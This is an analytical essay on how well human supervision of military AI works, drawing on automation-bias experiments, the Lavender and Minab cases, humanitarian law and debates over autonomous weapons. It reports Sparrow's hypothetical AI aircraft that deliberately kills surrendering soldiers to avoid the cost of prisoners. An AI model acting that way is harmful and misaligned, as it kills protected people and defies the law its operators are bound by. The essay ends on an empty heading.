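Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to judge whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. They recruited 1,000 people each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described the adviser as either extensively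 tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background from quiz questions, experience with programming and AI applications, and how much the person had heard about AI. People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and dropped to 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

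These percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so a higher figure isn't necessarily worse. Participants also got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, when guessing would get 50%. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to follow a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets changed to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. In the paper's statistical model, the chance of following wrong advice was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. Cadets also, sensibly,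 changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing.

Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the civilians, and people who know the answer need less advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when more people had used AI.

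Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably far too high, because the analysis seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier aircraft each, and AI advice on 44% of them, would produce about 520 rounds with AI advice in total, and the analysis includes 516.

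Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that used a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest for strikes likely to cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

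A lower approval rate is an improvement only if officers refuse strikes that should not go ahead, and comparing approval rates doesn't show whether they do. The participants also knew that nobody would die, and no commander was waiting for the next target.

Dobos and colleagues put 81 Australian trainee officers in charge of a simulated remote gun and showed each 12 short video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The stranger might be carrying a rifle, a phone or a camera. Some clips had labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to whether participants fired, apparently because they trusted their own eyes.

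An experiment with 81 people could miss a moderate effect. The label "rifle" also adds little for someone who can see the rifle. Automation bias seems more likely when the officer can't see the evidence, for example when software produces a list of names from large amounts of intelligence data.

### Whether the team beats its better member

Even a supervisor who weighs advice carefully may make the final decision worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a military supervisor does.

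Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A standard deviation measures how much results normally vary. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

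One set of experiments that they discuss used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer over the machine's, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine in the wrong cases.

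This weakens the usual case for supervision, because armed forces particularly want software for tasks it does better than people. If software identifies aircraft better than an officer does, asking the officer to confirm each identification will probably reduce accuracy. The officer would be worth consulting only if they had information the software lacks, such as the radio message.

There are two reasons not to apply the average directly to weapons. First, accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose software alone gets 73 of 100 contacts right but shoots at 8 harmless ones, while the software and an officer together get 69 right but shoot at only 2. A captain near an air route would probably choose the pair. Second, a navy can tell whether the software or the officer is better only after testing both under the same conditions. In a new situation it may not know, and relying entirely on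 the wrong one could be worse than combining them.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most disputed case of military supervision is Israel's use of two targeting systems in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people, as Common Dreams explains. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation published in April 2024 by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Yuval Abraham, who wrote it, spoke to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war.

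According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and the army allowed officers to adopt its lists without checking why it had chosen a person. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. The passage also gives an error rate of about 10%.

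The Israeli military replied that the software's output was only advisory and that people made the key targeting decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It did not deny that Lavender existed (Nover, *Israel’s lethal AI*). According to Sumability's summary of news coverage, *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, the military also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes.

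Kahn and colleagues call the account of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

Neither side has published records that would settle this. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer describing their own practice, so it can't establish an average. The 10% error rate is also hard to interpret because it depends on how the army defined a militant and how it checked. If the rate applied to everyone on the list, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake, but that doesn't show how many of them the army attacked.

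The length of the review may matter less than what the officer could check. If the software has wrongly marked a man as a militant, checking that he is male won't reveal the error, whether the check takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. If commanders accepted 90% confidence, they accepted that about one in ten people on the list would be there wrongly. Finding those people would require evidence that Lavender hadn't used, and much more time. Reviewing 37,000 people would take about 200 hours at 20 seconds each, but more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

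A difference in policy may explain why the reports from Gaza seem to conflict with the Israeli experiment, in which personnel distrusted the software. Participants in the experiment could refuse freely, while officers in Gaza reportedly had the army's general approval to adopt the lists. Following such a policy isn't automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, attributing the fault to senior commanders' decisions when procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual officers to be sceptical would then do little unless the army also changed its procedures.

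Supervision can also fail when every target is lawful. Shereshevsky, in work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, argues that software removes a practical limit on destruction. People working without it might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might find 50 in a day. The law doesn't require armies to attack lawful targets, and they used to leave many alone partly because they couldn't find or strike them. An officer who approves 50 targets a day one at a time never has to decide whether 50 is too many. Shereshevsky presents this argument as theoretical and acknowledges that a bitter urban war might be almost as destructive without the software.

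### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing about 120 children. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late September, so the public knew its findings only from officials who described them to Bloomberg. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the military's main database still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.

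The officials said some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence and helps prepare targets. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that these staff expected Maven to flag outdated or conflicting information. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

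If this account is right, the staff made an error of omission, meaning they failed to act because the machine gave no warning. The West Point experiment couldn't measure such errors because participants could reconsider only after receiving advice. Its low rate of automation bias therefore doesn't show that errors of omission are rare.

### How to make supervision work

The cadets' results suggest that training can help, which is encouraging. But a short introduction to AI could do harm if the pattern in Horowitz and Kahn's data is causal, because people with a little background relied on the advice more than those with none. Experience of the software's mistakes may be more useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An army could therefore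 plant known errors in exercises, as well as giving crews the difficult cases that Hawley wanted for Patriot. The planted errors would also test how well supervisors catch mistakes. If an officer catches 10 of 50, the army can't count on that officer to catch most real errors.

The evidence that showing the software's uncertainty improves decisions is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in performance when systems displayed their confidence or explained their answers. In the Israeli experiment, more detail made personnel as willing to accept the software's recommendations as a human analyst's, which helps only if those recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The content of the display probably matters a great deal. An officer who is told that the newest photograph of a building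 is seven years old has a specific reason to order another, but a confidence figure of 93% gives them nothing to check.

More time should help, though few of these studies isolate its effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time and also hid more of the aircraft in the pictures, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from time pressure. Slower review also requires more staff or fewer targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about 63 officers each working an eight-hour shift.

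The evidence for independent checks is stronger. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the software's output and verify it independently. A simple method is to have officers record their own assessment before they see the machine's. Both aircraft experiments used this method, so their results may underestimate automation bias in systems that show the recommendation first.

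A check also has to use different evidence from the system it is checking. American officers recognised the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 this way. A reviewer who reads the same outdated database as the software will probably miss the same mistakes. After Minab, Palantir added tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and they have already found some anomalies, according to an unnamed person cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Such tools could flag an old photograph, but they could find the analyst's 2019 note only if someone connected the system that held it.

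Limits on where a system may be used don't depend on anyone noticing its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better than people. Only three of the experiments they reviewed had tried this, and the average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. For targeting software, Shereshevsky and Shany suggest allowing its use only against high-value targets, or presuming a strike unlawful if it is expected to harm more than a fixed number of civilians. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that a fixed number might encourage an enemy to hide among civilians. Nobody has tested these limits in combat, but they would reduce the number of decisions and leave more time for each one.

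For a list of suspected militants, the most promising approach is probably to strictly limit how many names the software may produce, then check those names against separate intelligence. Better displays and more training would also help, but neither can give the reviewing officer new evidence.

### Whether a nominal supervisor is worse than none

If an officer approves everything, an army might do better to admit that the machine is making the decisions. A nominal supervisor takes up time, can be blamed for other people's choices, and makes the system look safer than it is.

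The false sense of safety is the most serious of these problems. Suppose software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. A commander who believes that officers catch 80% of mistakes expects 20 to get through and decides to use the system. If the officers actually catch only 5%, 95 get through. If the commander had known that the machine was effectively deciding alone, he might have refused to use it and avoided all 95 mistakes.

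However, the harm in this example comes from the commander's mistaken belief, which he can correct without dismissing the officers. Tests with planted errors would reveal the 5%. The army should then decide where to use the software as if nobody were supervising it, but keep the officers because they catch a few mistakes and can stop the attacks if a ceasefire begins or a report arrives that the software can't read.

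The argument for openly delegating the decision to a machine is stronger when delay is dangerous. If a ship must fire within eighteen seconds and its officer spends ten of them approving whatever the screen shows, the approval adds risk without adding judgement. The captain should then authorise automatic fire in advance, within limits, and leave the officer able to stop it. Delaying a planned strike on a building, even by ten hours, may do little harm. If the officer approves whatever the screen shows in that case, the sensible response is to provide the missing evidence and the power to refuse.

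Openly delegating decisions to software also wouldn't necessarily make armies more careful. A commander who ignores evidence that officers catch only 5% of the software's mistakes may just as readily ignore evidence that it is wrong 10% of the time.

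## Legal and moral objections that do not depend on accuracy

Most reasons for keeping people involved in military decisions concern mistakes, so they would weaken if software made fewer mistakes than people. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians by mistake in a battle, and an autonomous weapon doing the same job would kill five. Some lawyers and philosophers would still bar the machine from part of the job. They argue that the law requires people to make certain judgements, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the five deaths, or that a machine's decision to kill degrades its victim.

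### Three legal rules and one strike

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, limits attacks mainly through three rules. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. *Precautions* requires attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for example in their choice of weapon. In SafeGround's *Stay In Command* (2025), Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, explains that attackers must also be able to cancel or suspend an attack if the situation changes.

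Suppose an army suspects that a warehouse in a town contains rockets (all the figures are invented). Software that analyses lorry traffic and thermal images puts the probability at 90%. People work in a clothing workshop next door during the day. The staff consider three plans:

| Plan | Expected civilian deaths | Chance of destroying the rockets, if they are there now |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb, now | 12 | 95% |
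| Small bomb, now | 4 | 80% |
| Small bomb, at 3 a.m. | 0.5 | 56% |

The last chance is lower because the enemy has a 30% chance of moving the rockets before then.

A system can estimate a 90% chance that the warehouse contains rockets, but whether 90% is certain enough to attack is a legal judgement. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, attackers who are in doubt must presume that a normally civilian building is civilian, but the rule sets no percentage at which doubt ends.

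Every figure in the table is also a prediction, and software may well make better predictions than a tired staff officer. The rule on precautions then requires the staff to compare the plans. Using the small bomb instead of the large one spares an expected eight people and lowers the chance of success by 15 percentage points. Waiting until night spares another three or four people and lowers it by 24 points. Whether waiting is feasible depends partly on how much extra danger the army should accept to protect the people in the workshop, which is a value trade-off.

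Suppose the staff choose the small bomb now. There is a 90% chance that the rockets are there, and an 80% chance that the bomb destroys them if they are, so the strike has a 72% chance of destroying the rockets. Software can calculate this and estimate how many people the rockets would otherwise kill. But the law doesn't set how many workers' deaths are acceptable for a 72% chance of destroying the rockets. A commander could set a number in advance, but it would be out of date if the army had since captured the enemy's only launchers.

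A commander might approve a strike on a building that is expected to kill 4 civilians, and set a limit of ten. If a school bus stops outside while the aircraft is on its way, software could detect it, raise the estimate to 25 and call off the strike. This is a good use of automation, since a mistaken cancellation usually causes only a delay. But a strike that stays under the limit isn't necessarily lawful, because even one civilian death is excessive if the military advantage is trivial.

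In 2012, the roboticist Noel Sharkey similarly distinguished an "easy" proportionality problem from a "hard" one, according to Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). The easy problem is choosing the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school, which software might conceivably do. The hard problem is deciding whether the military advantage justifies any attack near the school. He thought only an accountable human commander could decide this.

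### Who has to make the legal judgement

The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* holds that people must make the legal determinations, including whether someone is a lawful target and whether civilian harm would be excessive, because the rules bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and only people can answer for breaking them. Commanders may use software's estimates, which the ICRC accepts can help them meet their legal obligation to consider all available information. But it thinks a commander who relies on one system's output alone is unlikely to meet that obligation. An officer who looked only at a screen showing 90% before attacking the warehouse would probably not meet it.

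An autonomous weapon creates a further problem because it selects its target after the last human decision. The ICRC (2021) warned that users have difficulty anticipating and limiting the effects of such weapons.

The opposing view is that a commander can make all the legal judgements when activating the weapon, as long as its effects are foreseeable. On this view, the law regulates the decision to attack and doesn't require anyone to examine each target just before impact. An officer who shells a wood full of enemy tanks doesn't choose which tank each shell hits. A captain who switches a ship's gun to automatic on the open sea knows that it will fire at fast objects heading for the ship. Commanders can make a weapon's effects more foreseeable by limiting the area, the time and the type of target.

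How well a commander can foresee whom an autonomous weapon will shoot depends on where it is used. *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (Anderson and Waxman, 2012) opens with a sentry robot that guards a perimeter, tells threats from harmless objects and shoots at the threats. The commander can foresee fairly well whom it will shoot if it guards a fenced strip that civilians can't enter, but at a base next to a village, the commander would also have to foresee a child climbing the fence to fetch a ball.

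The two sides disagree less about missile defence in practice than their principles suggest. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. In these settings, a commander knows most of the relevant facts when activating the weapon.

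The difficulty grows with the number of attacks that one activation covers. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy 20 military lorries along a road over a day, and correctly expects ten civilian deaths in total. That averages half a death per lorry, which the commander might reasonably accept. But 19 of the attacks may kill no civilians, while the other hits a lorry parked beside a bus and kills ten passengers. Anyone judging that attack by itself would probably call ten deaths excessive for one lorry. So besides predicting the average, the commander needs to know that no single attack will be unlawful.

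Better technology could help here, for example software that holds fire whenever another vehicle is within 50 metres of the lorry. But technology can't settle whether the law requires a human judgement about each attack, because that is a dispute over what the law means. The dispute covers attacks on both missiles and people, but foresight is much harder when the target is a person. A soldier, unlike a missile, can stop being a lawful target within a minute by surrendering or being wounded. The ICRC (2026) warns that anti-personnel systems endanger wounded, sick and surrendering fighters, and it proposes a treaty ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

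### Whether robots could obey the law better than soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots will eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is uncertain, and it feels no anger or fear. It could have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources in the same time. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report any crimes they commit, which might deter some of them. Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", software that blocks any action its rules classify as unlawful.

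Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. About 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Arkin says in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that if robots can do better, there may be a moral imperative to use them. He has also written that he opposes all killing and hopes nobody will ever need such weapons.

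The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall well short of the law's standards, but it provides no evidence about robots. Arkin acknowledges that "daunting problems" remain, including turning the law into a form that machines can use and telling fighters from civilians.

His strongest point is about self-protection. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier may have a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a suicide bomber. If letting a bomber through would be as bad as killing an innocent driver, the soldier should shoot if the probability that the driver is a bomber is above 50%. If only a robot stands at the checkpoint and losing it would be 1/99 as bad as killing an innocent driver, the threshold rises to 99%.

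However, an army can also keep its soldiers out of danger by using remotely controlled robots, which leave the decision to a person. Arkin replies in effect that people who kill from far away can become numb to it. This is a reason to select and train operators carefully, but it is only a weak reason to remove them.

Arkin also counts the "scenario fulfilment" of the Vincennes crew among the human failings that robots need not share. French and Lindsay (2022) use the same incident against him in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (Lisa Lindsay is not the Lindsay who writes with Goldfarb). They write that the Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that nobody in the command crew disagreed with the computer. The Pentagon's investigation contradicts both claims and better supports Arkin's account. French and Lindsay are more convincing on moral deskilling,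 which they explain with Aristotle's view that people become virtuous by practice.

#### Noel Sharkey's reply

Noel Sharkey argued in 2012 that robots lacked three things that distinction requires. Their sensors couldn't reliably tell active fighters from civilians, or from fighters who were wounded or surrendering. No one had written a definition of "civilian" that a computer could apply. Robots also couldn't understand a situation well enough to recognise, as a person can, that insurgents are burying their dead or that someone has forced a child to carry a rifle.

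These objections concern ability, so better technology could answer them, and some have already weakened. The missing definition matters less now that software learns from examples, as it does when it learns to recognise tanks. A current model might well recognise a funeral in a clear photograph. Tests would be needed to show whether it could do so reliably from a drone over a battlefield, but armies often lack the correctly labelled examples for such tests. Sharkey's objections apply mostly to attacks on people, because nobody needs to understand a missile's intentions to know that it is a lawful target.

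#### Peter Asaro's reply

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) raises an objection to Arkin that holds however accurate the machine is. He separates whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably from whether it ought to make them at all.

He argues that applying IHL is very different from following the rules of chess. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and ICRC guidance sets three conditions for this: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be designed to support one side against the other. A villager who shoots at a soldier attacking his family may cause serious harm directly, but he fails the third condition because he is defending them from unlawful violence. He therefore remains protected, though even a perfect camera recording of the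 shot might not show why he fired.

Asaro compares the decision to kill with a court's decision. He argues that due process includes the right to question how a rule applies to one's case and to appeal to human understanding. He concludes that no level of performance would make an automated system an acceptable replacement for a person in such decisions. He wants a treaty requiring an informed and considered human decision about every use of lethal force. A poorly trained person who must quickly approve a stream of targets wouldn't satisfy him, so he would presumably reject reviews like those reported for Lavender.

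The comparison with a court is strongest when an army puts a named man on a list of suspected militants, because the evidence against him might be wrong and someone has time to examine it. It is much weaker in combat, where a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier without a hearing and gunners kill people whose cases nobody has considered individually. If a commander's decision to shell a position counts as a considered one, a defender of autonomous weapons can reply that a careful decision to activate one should count too.

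Asaro's argument is strongest in policing. Human rights law lets police use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and the ICRC thinks anti-personnel autonomous weapons would probably be incompatible with this. The argument covers attacks on people, so it does not apply to shooting down an incoming missile or an unmanned drone, unless the defence might kill someone by mistake.

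### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine hasn't made an error. It knows that the soldiers want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers who might be responsible:

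- The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen. If the machine learns from experience, they also couldn't predict or control everything it would do.
- The commander accepted a risk, like an artillery officer who knows that shells sometimes go astray. But the more freely the machine chooses its targets, the less the commander controls its actions and the less fair it is to blame him for them.
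- The machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish it. Sparrow thinks that punishment requires suffering that people would find morally serious, and he doubts that machines will ever be capable of it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to carry the blame themselves. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death, because an army that can't offer its enemies at least that accountability treats them like vermin. He concludes that using these weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

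Sparrow's argument depends on a strong meaning of "autonomous". He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. Arkin says he doesn't use the word in the philosopher's sense, which involves free will. Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. A weapon that fires at anything it rates above 95% has no aims of its own, because people chose its training data, its threshold and where to use it. However, software without free will can still surprise the people who built it, so this reply answers only part of the problem.

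According to the *Reason* magazine article *Killer Robots*, a commander can already be liable for unreasonably failing to prevent a subordinate's violations, even without full control over the subordinate. In the article, the legal scholars Hollis and Margulies argue that states and commanders could be held responsible for robots in a similar way.

Blame is easier to assign when someone was careless. If testers warn that a weapon mistakes buses for troop carriers and an officer still activates it beside a bus station, the officer is clearly to blame. If the designers, testers and officer all acted reasonably and the weapon hits a bus anyway, a court may have nobody to convict. The same is true of a shell that goes astray despite every precaution.

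The responsibility gap can appear even with people at the controls, as it did when a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003. The crew followed their rules, engineers who weren't there had set the classification criteria, and US Central Command found no negligence. The machine had no free will, but responsibility still disappeared because many people each contributed a little. Sparrow anticipates a version of this problem in which a pilot relies on AI to label other aircraft as friend or foe. Requiring human approval therefore doesn't close the gap by itself.

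An army could ask a senior officer to accept responsibility in advance for everything a weapon does within stated limits. This would reduce the unfairness that worries Sparrow, since the officer would know the terms, and it would give the officer a good reason to refuse a poorly tested weapon. The arrangement would work badly if the army pressed junior officers into accepting. It also wouldn't make the officer guilty of a war crime he neither intended nor could have prevented, so victims' families would still need compensation from the state.

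The responsibility gap concerns any attack that kills people, including one in which a missile defence system hits an airliner. It rarely arises when the system intercepts a real missile, because that usually kills no one. Better technology can narrow the gap, since fewer errors mean fewer unexplained deaths and detailed logs make it easier to find out who decided what. But if Sparrow is right, machines that choose more freely will widen the gap even as they become more accurate.

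### Whether being killed by a machine violates dignity

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would violate human dignity because they can't understand the value of a life and reduce people to data points. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, held that using these weapons to kill would be wrong even if they followed IHL better than people do. As Amanda Sharkey recounts, he thought the weapons treat a target as an object to destroy and remove any chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He also thought the people in whose name a machine kills lose dignity, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision. *Crimes of Dispassion* similarly argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the targets and those who do the killing, and so weaken moral restraint.

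Critics reply that war violates dignity in many ways and that these writers haven't shown what is special about machines. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher accepts that living under such weapons could cause civilians enough dread to violate their dignity, but remotely controlled drones can cause the same dread. According to Sharkey, Pop points out in the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that if dignity means the ability to direct one's own life, any weapon that kills people violates it. If dignity means a high rank that all people share, being killed by a lesser thing might be an insult, but opponents of the weapons don't generally argue this. Sharkey concludes that campaigners would be wiser not to rely on dignity alone.

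In his later paper *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow concludes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics sometimes claim, but strong enough to support a ban. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the moral difference between these weapons and accepted ones illusory.

The reply is convincing for long-range weapons. Suppose a shell fired from 20 kilometres away kills a soldier asleep in a trench, or an autonomous drone kills him with the same explosive. In both cases, nobody has considered him as an individual, and he has no chance to surrender. The drone might still be worse if a commander had only ordered it to search the valley for six hours and nobody had chosen to attack that trench. But this difference is in how specific the human decision was, and an army could remove it by giving the drone narrower orders.

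The dignity argument has more force at close range. A guard facing a wounded man may spare him out of pity even when the law would allow a shot, but a guard as angry as some of the troops in Arkin's survey may treat him worse than the law allows. If machines could reliably recognise surrender, part of the worry would disappear. Greater accuracy would not answer the claim that a machine can't understand what it is taking away, though that claim applies only to attacks on people.

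Acting on the objection may also lead to more deaths. In the battle where soldiers would mistakenly kill ten civilians and the machine five, barring the machine would result in five more civilian deaths. Someone who treats dignity as an absolute limit has to accept those extra deaths, and would have to accept them even if there were five hundred. Anyone who instead treats dignity as one good among others has to say how many extra deaths they would accept to protect it.

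An army can often avoid this choice by firing only when both a soldier and the machine approve. If the soldiers are as careful as they would be alone, this would kill at most five civilians by mistake, because the machine would block every other mistaken shot. A person would also decide on each killing, as Asaro and Heyns want. However, the army would miss some enemy fighters whom either the soldier or the machine wrongly rejected, and it would lose the time the soldier needs to decide.

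## What governments require and what states are negotiating

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the 2023 document that defines semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as NDTV quotes it. It does not require a person in the loop. A captain who sets the rules for a ship's gun and then switches it to automatic is exercising judgement, as is an officer who approves each shot. The Arms Control Association notes that the directive's phrase has lacked a clear definition.

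The directive's more specific rules require a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

Senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before units receive it. The directive exempts several kinds of system from this senior review:

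- Semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage objects rather than people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that engage objects to defend unmanned vehicles.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal means such as jamming, against objects.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need, though not the legal review.

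The exemption for defending ships and bases makes sense for Phalanx, but it would probably also cover Patriot's automatic mode, since an operator supervises it and it engages aircraft and missiles. The exemption depends on what the weapon defends and what it shoots at, but not on how many friendly aircraft fly nearby, which was a large part of why Patriot was dangerous in 2003.

### American changes in 2026

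The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. It also states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to passages on NDTV. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. The Pentagon has not released the document, and the latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check how the doctrine reconciles its warnings with the possible use of fully autonomous systems.

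In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new directive. An update could tighten the phrase about appropriate judgement, remove it, or change only the review procedure, so the deadline alone gives little indication of how the policy will change.

Congress has considered a more detailed set of rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee put them into its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June, and the Arms Control Association lists what they would require of an autonomous weapon:

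- Operators can supervise it, intervene and terminate its operation.
- Fail-safe mechanisms let people take manual control.
- Controllers receive enough data to monitor it.
- The system keeps records of the data and logic behind its target selection.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, which would make it harder for a defence secretary to abandon. The committee is hardly opposed to the weapons, since it urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Republicans on the committee accepted text that largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, so the rules had support from both parties at that stage. But the rules, like the ban on AI nuclear launches, depend on the whole defence bill, which had not become law by mid-November.

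Two of the draft's provisions would produce evidence. One would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that systems are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". The draft as described sets no maximum failure rate, so a system could pass after 300 trials without a failure or after three million. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If a third of the money pays for a third of the trials, the lowest failure rate that trials without a failure can rule out would triple.

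The other provision would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This is a good idea, because Patriot crews and commanders in 2003 needed to know about earlier misclassifications. To calculate a failure rate, the department would also have to count how often units used each system. Ten near misses would be alarming if a system had been activated 100 times, but might be a better record than any human crew's if it had been activated 100,000 times.

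#### What the auditors found

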